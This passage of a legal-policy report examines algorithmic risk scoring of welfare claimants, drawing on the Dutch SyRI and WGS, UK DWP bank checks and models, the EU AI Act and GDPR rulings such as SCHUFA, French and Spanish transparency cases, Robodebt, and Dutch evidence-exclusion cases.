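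The government can also designate further partnerships, which might include one for benefit fraud. An amending act, Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), followed a week after the WGS to guarantee parliament a say in these designations. SyRI had no comparable provision for political debate before each new use.

The WGS has other safeguards that SyRI lacked. The IT news site Computable reports that people receive a notice when the organisations exchange their data. A legality advisory committee also advises on whether the processing is lawful, which is the closest equivalent to the review the Hague judges found lacking in SyRI. However, in its advice on the draft decree implementing the act, published in Staatscourant (2024), the Council of State suggested reconsidering the committee's composition to strengthen its independence and authority.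 Even with a better composition, the committee could only advise, as SyRI's steering group did, though it has a basis in law that the steering group lacked.

Opinions on the act differed partly because people compared it with different things. In the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, Boris Dittrich of the liberal party D66 compared it with existing practice. Public bodies had shared data for years under agreements among themselves, sometimes to citizens' detriment, and the bill gave this sharing a legal basis and extra safeguards. He also considered the bill a great improvement on the original draft. The pro-European party Volt voted against it.

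The trade union FNV and the National Client Participation Council, which both took part in the SyRI case, feared another childcare benefits affair, according to Computable. The data protection authority had opposed several drafts of the bill, but the ministers made changes and went ahead. Under Article 36(4) of the GDPR, a government must consult the authority on such bills but does not have to follow its advice.

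Dittrich's comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a claimant can challenge a published law more easily than a private agreement. But his argument for having a law doesn't justify this particular form of review. Parliament could have given the partnerships a legal basis and also required an outside body to approve their risk models.

### Britain's bank checks and their reviewer

The British government chose a review after the event. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send banks an "eligibility verification notice". The bank must search for accounts that receive certain means-tested benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify. For example, savings above £16,000 usually disqualify a Universal Credit claimant. The bank sends DWP details of the matching accounts, but not what people have bought.

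This design is better than SyRI's in some respects. The savings limit comes from the benefit rules, so it is clearly relevant, and DWP does not receive the balances of people who show no sign of a problem. But banks have to search the accounts of people whom nobody suspects. A match can also have an innocent explanation. A woman might hold £20,000 in compensation that the rules disregard, or receive her father's benefit in an account that contains her own savings.

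The UK Government's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025) brought the bank power and the provision for an independent reviewer into force together, two months after the Act passed. DWP still needed a code of practice. A ministerial statement of 14 May, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* (Western, 2026), announced the final version. The charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) points out that this means DWP can start using the power.

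DWP had consulted the public on a draft of the code. According to DWP's *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act*, the part on bank checks received only 12 relevant responses, and the department did not consider comments that only disagreed with the Act. This was legitimate because Parliament had already decided to create the power, but it meant the consultation could improve how DWP uses the notices without testing whether it should have them.

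The Act requires the minister to appoint an independent person to review how DWP uses the notices. Westminster Brief's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* records that the government amended the bill late in its passage to make ministers disclose relevant information to the reviewer. This duty addresses a problem the Hague judges could not overcome when they had to assess SyRI without seeing its indicators.

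However, the reviewer reports on checks that have already happened and cannot block a notice. If DWP chose a poor indicator, banks might search millions of accounts before anyone independent noticed. The review concerns the bank notices, so if DWP later used the matches in a wider risk model, the reviewer might not see the other records or the weights, and would have the same partial view as each of SyRI's participating agencies.

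The advantage of a review afterwards is that the reviewer can compare how many matches led to a correct finding with how many led to a pointless enquiry, which no impact assessment can do. Ideally, a government would use both kinds of review, getting outside approval for a small trial and then having someone who has seen the results decide whether to expand it.

### What the AI Act will require

Point 5(a) of Annex III to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. According to *Recital 58*, this is because claimants typically depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

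In its examples for point 5(a), the European Commission treats a system that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. The Commission thus rejects the argument, often made by agencies, that a score only selects cases and a human decides. A tool that merely directs an application to the right office falls outside point 5(a).

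These examples appear to come from guidelines that were still a draft in May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. SyRI might not have been subject to any of these duties if it really was a list of points officials wrote by hand.

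Article 27 requires a public authority to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system of this kind. The authority must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

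Unlike Article 35 of the GDPR, Article 27 has no exception for processing that the government assessed when it made the law, but the authority can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority but does not have to wait for approval. The supplier must test and document the system first, but for benefit systems it also checks its own compliance. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

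A benefit office that bought a model would have two self-assessments, its own and the supplier's. Neither meets the court's demand for independent review, but both leave a record that outsiders can examine. Equality bodies, for example, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets an authority refer to its GDPR impact assessment, or copy relevant parts, instead of answering the same question twice. This saves work, but a gap in the GDPR assessment, such as a failure to consider what the linked files reveal together, can easily end up in both documents.

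The same amendments make it easier to test a system for bias in advance. Since 27 July 2026, authorities that use high-risk systems may use sensitive data for these tests under the same conditions as suppliers, but the Act does not require them to run the tests.

The amendments also postponed the duties for benefit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older systems have longer to comply.

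| Benefit score | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| First used on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Used before then, but significantly redesigned on or after that date | From the redesign |
| Used before then, with no significant redesign | By 2 August 2030 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but a benefit office using an older risk score may have two more years to comply. This gives agencies a reason to introduce new scores before December 2027 and change them as little as possible afterwards. The amended Act also does not specify whether regularly retraining a model counts as a significant change in design. Retraining gives the model new weights, which can change who faces a check even if the variables and method stay the same.

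## Finding out about a score and getting it explained

Regulators and committees can review a score thoroughly without Ms Visser ever learning that it exists. Suppose the benefit office asks her for six months of bank statements. A neighbour with a similar claim was not asked, so she suspects that a computer picked her. Data protection law entitles her to some information in any case, but she has a firm right to the reasoning behind the score only if the score counts as an automated decision.

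### What the office must tell her, and what she can ask for

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an office that collects data from Ms Visser must tell her why it wants them, on what legal ground, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. If the office gets data about her from elsewhere, such as her wage records, Article 14 requires it to give her similar information and to tell her the source. Benefit offices are often exempt from this second duty because it doesn't apply to transfers that a law expressly provides for.

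The claimant probably received the Article 13 notice as a web page when she applied. A sentence such as "we use your data to check your entitlement" may have been the only hint of a score. Neither article requires the office to write to her when it gives her a high score, unless the score falls under the rules on automated decisions.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a claimant ask whether the benefits office holds data about her. The office normally has a month to answer, send her a copy of the data, and tell her their purpose, source and recipients. The copy should include her score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring case, the CJEU held that a customer could use the ordinary right of access to get the profile a company had generated about her.

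Ms Visser would then know what went into the score and what came out, but not how they were connected. Her file might list the car, her son's age and her changing wages beside a probability of 38%, without showing whether the car made any difference. To find out, she needs what Article 15(1)(h) calls "meaningful information about the logic involved". The office must provide this "at least" for automated decisions under Article 22. The words "at least" leave room for explaining other scores, but do not clearly require it.

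National law can also restrict access. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, a public body that runs a risk assessment system to detect unlawful claims for public money may withhold a person's risk classification, to the extent that disclosing it would stop the system from working effectively. In Britain, a claimant in Ms Visser's position might therefore get her wage records but not her score.

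### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is much the same as what benefit agencies say about their risk scores.

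The CJEU (2023) rejected this defence. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the CJEU treated it as a decision in its own right.

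The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never complains. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefit office would need the last exception. According to the CJEU, the safeguards must at least let people have a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision. The law must also provide for sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and protection against discrimination, and it may not set aside general principles such as data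 minimisation. A statute that only tells an agency to combat fraud would fall well short of these requirements.

### Does a list for investigators count?

A benefit score is clearly produced by automated processing, and the CJEU's concept of a decision is broad enough to include it, but its effect is harder to establish. Lenders nearly always refused loans to people with a low credit score, whereas a high risk score leads to a check that many claimants pass. An office can therefore argue that it bases its decisions about money on bank statements and home visits, and hardly at all on the score.

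When choosing whom to check, however, inspectors draw strongly on the score if they check nearly everyone on the list and hardly anyone else. A claimant must then show that being checked significantly affects them. The Hague court thought that even an unused SyRI risk report had a significant effect on private life, though it left the Article 22 question undecided. A short letter asking Ms Visser to confirm her son's wages probably does not have a significant effect. An unannounced home visit might, and a suspension of payments almost certainly does.

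The following assessments apply this reasoning to several arrangements, as if EU law covered all of them.

| What happens after scoring | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The system suspends payments to everyone above a cut-off | Almost certainly |
| The system sends the highest scores to fraud investigators, as in Sweden | Arguably, if the investigations are intrusive |
| A local authority has to review almost every flagged claim | Arguably, especially if it stops payments when people do not reply |
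| Inspectors choose from a ranked list and also use other information, as in France | Less likely, unless they nearly always follow the ranking |
| Caseworkers receive flagged and unflagged files together, without the scores | Probably not, as far as their findings are concerned |

The CJEU's argument about the gap in protection is weaker when the same office calculates and uses the score, because that office can explain it. But if a ministry scores claimants and municipalities check them, a municipality may know as little about the score as OQ's bank did.

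A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. For a benefit score, a court would need to know how many flagged and how many unflagged people the office checked, and how often inspectors rejected a suggestion. The human choice looks like a formality if inspectors open 970 of the 1,000 files on a list, but it looks real if they open 300 and can explain why they left the rest. The claimant has to argue this point before she gets an explanation, but only the office has the figures.

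### What an explanation has to contain

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The company later sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

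An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check these, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own score.

The CJEU, by contrast, confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision, covering "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that right, because most people could not use them. Even if its system is complicated, an organisation must give a concise and intelligible explanation, and people must be able to tell which of their data the organisation used.

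The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For Ms Visser, this is easy to calculate with the French formula. The household with a 38% probability would have had one of about 22% if the oldest child had been under 19, or about 19% if it had received less from the top-up for low earners. Ms Visser would learn from this that the office had picked her for facts that involve no wrongdoing, and she could spot errors, such as a wrong birth date for her son.

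A claimant can learn from this kind of explanation what raised her score, but not whether those facts are good signs of an incorrect claim or whether the model treats women fairly. An office could also mention only the least embarrassing factors. Experts would need the formula, the weights and the results of past checks to find such problems, so a short explanation for claimants cannot replace fuller disclosure to someone who can test the system.

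### How courts weigh secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a state cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

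This procedure would suit benefit scores. A judge could look at the weights in private and order the office to name the three facts that counted most against Ms Visser, while keeping the cut-off secret. The Dutch State had refused to let anyone outside the government examine SyRI's indicators, so the judges could not assess them.

A benefit agency usually wants to protect its fraud checks, not a trade secret. Article 23 of the GDPR allows proportionate restrictions on people's rights for such public interests, as long as they respect the essence of those rights. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned the rights of companies and other individuals, so it does not settle how much an agency may withhold to protect its checks. Its reasoning still makes a blanket refusal difficult to defend, because the judges stressed that conflicting interests should not leave a person with no information at all.

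### Changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the member states' first compromise text left out the plan to weaken the article.

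The European Parliament is not due to settle its position on the package until February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), so the existing Article 22 still applies. The proposed change on contracts would make little difference to benefit offices anyway, because a benefit is not a contract.

Britain has already replaced its version of the rule on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Organisations can make most such decisions without special authorisation, except those that use sensitive data, but they must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

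### France: a generous right that rarely works

French administrative law gives people rights to notice and explanation that do not depend on Article 22. Since the Digital Republic Act of 2016, an individual decision taken "on the basis of" an algorithm must include a statement that one was used. On request, the administration must explain the rules and the main features of how it applied them, including the weights it gave to the person's own situation. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, notes that these duties also apply when an algorithm only contributes to the decision.

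The ombudsman receives few complaints about such systems. People usually dispute the result rather than the process behind it, because they cannot see that a computer was involved. The Senate had added the compulsory notice to the 2016 law, against the government's wishes, because people cannot ask about an algorithm if they don't know it exists.

Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, tested how well the right to information about algorithms works. In 2023 they sent requests about 14 algorithms to public and private bodies under French and European access rules. Only six gave a substantive reply, and five of those refused. The sixth, the public employment service, released the source code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails.

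The researchers then collected 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that mentioned the 2016 right. All but two concerned social benefits, mostly demands to repay money. One lawyer with a background in technology law, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in 90% of the cases, so the rulings do not show that algorithms cause problems only in benefits.

The argument succeeded once, in December 2022, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise found a demand to repay housing benefit unlawful because it did not mention the algorithm. In nearly all the other cases, the judges distinguished the algorithm that selected the claimant from the official's later decision to reclaim the money. Because an official had checked the file, they held that the decision was not based on the algorithm.

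Some courts made the right even harder to use. Judges implied in eight rulings that it applied only if the algorithm was the sole basis for a decision, a condition that comes from a different law. In five rulings, they criticised claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm had played a part, although claimants would have learned this from the missing notice. In 37 rulings, judges treated the notice as a formality whose absence could not make a decision unlawful.

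Ducros and colleagues object that the judges split a single process in two, since the demand for repayment depended on the check, which depended on the score. This is true, but it isn't enough to support the claimants' case, because an anonymous tip can also start a check, and the overpayment an inspector finds may be real either way. The stronger argument is that people should know how an office selects them for checks, whether or not they owe money.

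The SCHUFA ruling may help with that argument. The researchers note that it would make the score a decision separate from the repayment demand. They therefore suggest that claimants challenge the selection itself, although French courts have not settled whether selection is a decision they can review. Almost all the claimants in the sample had raised the missing notice as one of several reasons to cancel a debt. A claimant who first asked for the rules and then sued over a refusal would put the question to the judges more directly.

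### Spain: access to the source code

Spain's Supreme Court took transparency further in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had concluded that the program turned away people entitled to the discount. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed.

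The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio BOSCO's code. It held that neither intellectual property nor security justified the refusal in this case, and that citizens need to be able to check programs that public bodies use to decide on social rights. Because Civio relied on the law on access to public information, it did not have to show that BOSCO had processed Civio's data. Groups can use this route even if no individual claimant is willing to sue.

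BOSCO, however, applies published rules on income and family size, so its code should contain no secret criteria for suspecting people. Anyone can compare the code with the law and look for mistakes. The judges did not have to decide whether disclosure would help people avoid a fraud check, and a ministry could use that difference to resist a similar request for a risk score.

Source code is also less informative about a trained model. The code for a logistic regression looks much the same whether having a young child raises or lowers the score, because the weights are in a separate file. Rotterdam's critics could test its model only because they had the model file and claimants' records as well as the code. A request for information about a risk score should therefore specify the weights, the list of variables and the test results.

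### Britain: disclosure in instalments

Britain has no equivalent of the French notice, and most of what the public knows about DWP's models has come out under pressure. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes the group's attempt to obtain the impact assessment for the models used in Universal Credit. DWP first refused to release any of it. It produced a heavily redacted copy after the data protection regulator intervened, and disclosed more during a tribunal hearing.

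Sometimes the disclosed facts favoured the department. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes an investigation that Foxglove, a legal campaign group, began in 2021 with disabled people in Manchester who feared that an algorithm was unfairly singling them out. After three years, Foxglove learned that caseworkers did not see the risk scores and received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. It found no evidence that the algorithm affected the outcome of their reviews, and the case ended.

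Hiding the scores from caseworkers is a sensible safeguard because it stops them from treating a high score as evidence. DWP could have said at the start that it did this, and saved both sides three years. However, Foxglove could establish only what DWP told it about this system, and it suspects that other systems treat disabled people unfairly.

More figures exist for the Advances Model, which scores requests for early loans. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP's most senior official gave MPs the first figures on the model's results. Over three years, staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, compared with the 1.4 million advances DWP paid out in 2024–25. The official attributed most of the fall in advances fraud to other measures.

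DWP's fairness analysis, which it published after long resistance, showed that the model referred people aged 35 and over more often, although staff were less likely to reject their requests. It also referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected similar shares of both groups' referrals. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. Outsiders could not have pressed for retraining without the analysis, and fraudsters could hardly have used it to avoid referral, since they cannot change their age.

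DWP has since added the model to the government's public register of algorithms, but it blacked out 17 of the entry's fields. These include how much data the model uses, how the department collects it and who it shares it with. DWP relies on an exemption for information that could hamper the detection of crime. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people have no formal way to appeal against a redaction in the register, whereas they can appeal if they have made a freedom of information request.

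In October 2026, DWP told the UK Parliament that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This statement is hard to assess. It can be literally true of the Advances Model, which refers high-risk loan requests to an employee who approves or declines them, because DWP may not call that a fraud investigation. But a claimant who needs the loan to pay rent has to wait for the employee's decision, and may not know why it is taking longer.

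The answer also left out the number of rejected advances, although the department had already given it to other MPs. That number would not have been enough to calculate a hit rate, because it excludes the flagged requests that staff approved.

Housing benefit comes closer to the situation in SCHUFA. According to Big Brother Watch, DWP scores all claimants and sends their local councils a list of the 400,000 it considers most likely to have incorrect payments. Councils can usually skip only people they have reviewed recently. Everyone else on the list receives a letter demanding documents, generally within a month, and may lose the benefit if they don't reply. Only 34% of these reviews led to a change in payment, compared with 68% in the pilot the department used to justify the scheme.

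Some councils have also bought scores from private companies to decide how much proof a new applicant must provide. Low-risk applicants might need only copies of documents, while high-risk ones had to show originals and might get a home visit. Officials could raise a score but not lower it, so they could not correct one that was too high. If EU law applied, this would be a strong case for treating the score as a decision.

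### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

Agencies argue that people who know how a score works will change their answers to avoid a check. The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would disclose and whether a claimant could use it.

| Information | Could a claimant exploit it? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses age, number of children or past overpayments | Hardly, since she cannot change these facts | Publish it |
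| The model uses wages reported by employers | Only with an employer's help | Publish it |
| The model uses a declared rent or the absence of a partner | Yes, by lying, but the office can check the answer | Publish the variable, and perhaps withhold its weight |
| The office ignores income changes below €200 | Yes, by keeping each false change just below the limit | Withhold it, but show it to an independent reviewer |
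| Hit rates and differences between groups | No | Publish them |

The table treats each variable's effect as separate. A dishonest claimant who knew the weights and the cut-off could calculate which combination of answers would keep her off the list. But many of the answers that lower a score also reduce the benefit or require a lie that the office can detect. If Ms Visser falsely said that her son had moved out, her housing benefit might change, and the municipality's register would still list him at her address.

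Some adaptation by claimants would be welcome. If late income declarations raise a claimant's risk score, publishing this encourages people to declare on time, which helps the office pay the right amount. However, fraudsters who declare on time would become slightly harder to find.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for organised fraud. When DWP first let people apply online for Universal Credit advances, it suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months, according to Trendall. A gang that applies under many false identities can invent details that Ms Visser cannot change, such as age and number of children. It can also submit slightly different applications to see which ones get through. An agency could reasonably keep more of a model secret if it looks for organised fraud than if it looks for honest mistakes by existing claimants.

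Even then, the agency can explain a check after it has finished, or publish the weights of a model it no longer uses. The French family benefit offices now publish the formula of a score in current use, which makes it harder for other agencies to claim that any disclosure would be disastrous. An agency that wants to keep a field secret should have to explain how someone could exploit knowing it. That would be easy for a €200 limit, but much harder for the total amount of data in a model.

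### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will help some claimants find out that a risk-scoring system was used on them, a problem most of the French claimants could not overcome. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to assist in making them. Because it includes decisions that a system only assists, this duty covers far more than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to solely automated decisions. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists this right among those given fixed application dates by the amendments to the Act, so claimants will have to wait for it along with the other postponed duties.

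Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so an office could not avoid explaining its score just because an inspector had signed the final letter.

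But Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, a phrase very close to the one that French judges interpreted narrowly. An office could argue that it based a repayment demand on bank statements and that the score only selected the file for inspection. Ms Visser could reply that the right to know a system's role in the "procedure" makes little sense if it excludes the selection that started the procedure. The CJEU may have to choose between these readings.

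Article 86 also does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, so governments may try to rely on laws that protect fraud checks from disclosure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs solely automated decisions. If officials wrote the list of points by hand, neither article applies, and Ms Visser would have to rely on the GDPR and whatever her national law offers.

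## Challenging the decision and the system

Suppose Ms Visser's score leads to a check, and the benefit office demands €2,400 back because she did not report her son's wages. She can dispute the decision by arguing that she owes less, or nothing. She can dispute the investigation by arguing that the office selected or questioned her unlawfully and may not use what it found. She can also challenge the scoring system, even if she owes the money. These challenges go to different bodies and need different evidence, so she could win one and lose the others.

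### Why an appeal rarely reaches the score

An appeal against a benefit decision is about entitlement. If Ms Visser's son earned €800 a month and she did not report it, the overpayment is the same whether the office found it through a score, a neighbour's tip or chance. A tribunal can decide the case from the son's payslips without mentioning the score. The focus on entitlement also gives her some protection, because a high score does not prove that she owes anything.

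The office must give reasons, but these usually concern the decision itself: the rule it applied, the facts, the period and the calculation. An article in Counsel says that claimants in Britain are entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal. It also suggests that they may be able to challenge a decision nobody can explain, on the grounds that the reasons are inadequate. British law has let computers make benefit decisions since 1998, on the presumption that humans are responsible for those computers. A claimant could therefore also object if nobody really oversees the system.

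The Dutch data protection authority expects more in its advice of October 2024, which *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) discusses. If profiling prompted an agency to consider a decision, the agency should tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. Even an agency with good grounds for secrecy should mention the profiling in general terms. Ms Visser would then learn about the score while she could still appeal.

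The outcome of an appeal often depends on who has to prove what. As a rule, applicants must show that they qualify for a benefit, and an office that wants money back must show that it paid too much. But claimants also have a duty to provide information. If Ms Visser refuses to say who lives with her, the office cannot establish what she is entitled to, and it may be able to stop her benefit for that reason without proving that she has a partner.

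An office can shift much of the burden to claimants by demanding documents they cannot easily get. Gilman (2026) describes in *Code and Consequences* how parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair had to prove their innocence but could not find out which evidence was missing.

### Robodebt: an average in place of evidence

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's benefit payments with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records contained only a total for the year, which the system divided evenly over the fortnights.

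This example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit rule. A waiter is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives benefits. He then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. His income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 per fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for every fortnight he was on benefits. If the rules deduct 50 cents for each dollar above A$200, it calculates a debt of A$400 per fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although he owes nothing.

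The tax record in this example is accurate, and the average would have been harmless for someone who earned the same wage all year. The error affects people with casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Robodebt caused this harm without a risk score. An inspector who follows up a score normally looks for separate evidence, such as payslips. Robodebt used the computer's estimate as the evidence, and people had to disprove it or pay. For the waiter, disproving it could mean finding payslips from an employer that had since closed.

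The government sent such debt notices to about 526,000 people, according to Gilman. In November 2019, it consented to a Federal Court order declaring Deanna Amato's debt invalid, in a case she had brought. An average could not show what she had earned in any given fortnight. The government ended the scheme that month and announced refunds for more than 380,000 people in May 2020.

A class action led to an A$112 million settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that this sum covered interest and legal costs. The government also promised not to pursue certain people for invalid debts and agreed to court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

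A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in 2023. According to Gilman's summary, it found that the scheme had shifted the burden of proof to claimants, who found it almost impossible to reach a human decision-maker. Some took out loans or emptied their pension savings to repay debts. Ministers continued to defend the scheme after its failings became widely apparent in 2017.

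The commission's work also reopened the question of compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that it revealed officials' attempts to mislead earlier investigations, which the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. The class action's lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to pay more. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

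The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and the earlier settlement. That averages A$3,800 for each of the about 125,000 registered claimants. They may receive less because, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the applicants and their litigation funder plan to ask the court to divide this sum. The government will separately pay up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme.

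Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, but the individually assessed ones only from mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Someone who lost a home may prefer to wait for that loss to be assessed, while someone with a smaller loss may prefer the quicker payment.

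### When an unlawful profile makes evidence unusable

If Ms Visser cannot deny the overpayment, she may still be able to argue that the office must disregard its evidence. Dutch courts have developed this argument furthest in cases about municipalities that searched for undeclared property abroad.

The Central Appeals Tribunal, or Centrale Raad van Beroep (2017), heard a case from Almelo about a couple on social assistance. The municipality had looked for claimants who had a foreign nationality, had lived or been born abroad, or whose parents met any of these criteria. It narrowed the group using their holidays and signs of fraud, then focused on 238 people with a link to Turkey. It investigated 20, all with Turkish nationality.

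A Turkish law firm working for the municipality found that the husband owned a building plot, which a local estate agent valued at €23,000. The couple confirmed in an interview that they had owned it since 1995. Almelo withdrew their benefit because they had too much property.

The tribunal did not object to risk profiles in themselves. In 2015 it had accepted that a municipality may investigate claimants of non-Dutch origin who are of a certain age and have a certain pattern of holidays, if experience and objective criteria justify this. But Almelo could not explain how many people of each nationality remained after each step. Since it had investigated only people with a Turkish background, it needed "very weighty reasons" for treating them differently.

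Almelo argued that it had a reliable partner in Turkey, that investigations elsewhere were difficult, and that many local claimants were of Turkish origin. The judges found this insufficient because Almelo had not substantiated its claim about other countries and also had claimants of many other nationalities. They ruled that Almelo had discriminated and could not use the evidence from Turkey. They also excluded the interview because it was inseparable from that evidence.

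The couple did not necessarily keep their benefit, however. The tribunal ordered Almelo to decide again and allowed it to start a new, lawful investigation. Almelo could start from the couple's own valuation of the plot, at €9,721, which they had submitted when they disputed the refusal of a new application. The tribunal did not exclude that document, although it could not support the original decision because it covered the wrong period.

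In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2018), the government reported that in other cases the tribunal had accepted some municipal investigations but ruled against others that singled out people of Turkish nationality or ethnicity.

Under the general test Çapkurt describes, Dutch courts exclude evidence if the authority obtained it in a way so contrary to what people may expect of a properly acting government that any use of it would be unacceptable. Breaches of fundamental rights, such as the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, usually meet this test, but a breach of the GDPR does not automatically do so.

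Suppose an office selects Ms Visser by fair and objective criteria but forgets to consult its data protection officer. She could complain about that, but a judge would probably still consider the payslips as evidence. She would have a much stronger case for excluding them if the office had selected her because of her origin. This is one reason Dutch challenges to profiling have relied more on the Convention than on the GDPR.

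Secrecy can also weaken an authority's position. Çapkurt mentions a 2020 case in which Eindhoven could not explain why it considered someone's address worth investigating, so the judges could not test whether its profiling complied with the Convention. Asking how the office chose her may therefore help a claimant even if the office refuses to answer, because she may be able to use the refusal in her case.

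Evidence that an authority gathers after an unlawful step may still be usable if it is sufficiently separate from that step. In a case about a suspected shared household, Centrale Raad van Beroep (2010) held that an anonymous tip about someone's living situation was not a reasonable ground for a home visit. The visit was therefore unlawful, but the municipality could use the results of its further investigation. In Almelo, by contrast, the follow-up interview had depended entirely on the unlawful search.

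A municipality that relies on a claimant's consent to a home visit must prove that she understood what she was agreeing to, as the government told the Tweede Kamer. If inspectors have no reasonable ground for the visit, they must tell her that refusing will not affect her benefit. Even if she refuses, the municipality can request her water consumption from the supplier and use it as evidence that she lives elsewhere.

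The exclusion rule had its largest effect on DUO's student grant checks. In October 2024, a court ruled against DUO and held that the agency had obtained its evidence unlawfully, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024). The minister expected DUO's other decisions to fail for the same reason and so chose to reverse them all. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reported that more than 10,000 students qualified for repayment. Repayments began in September 2025, according to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer.

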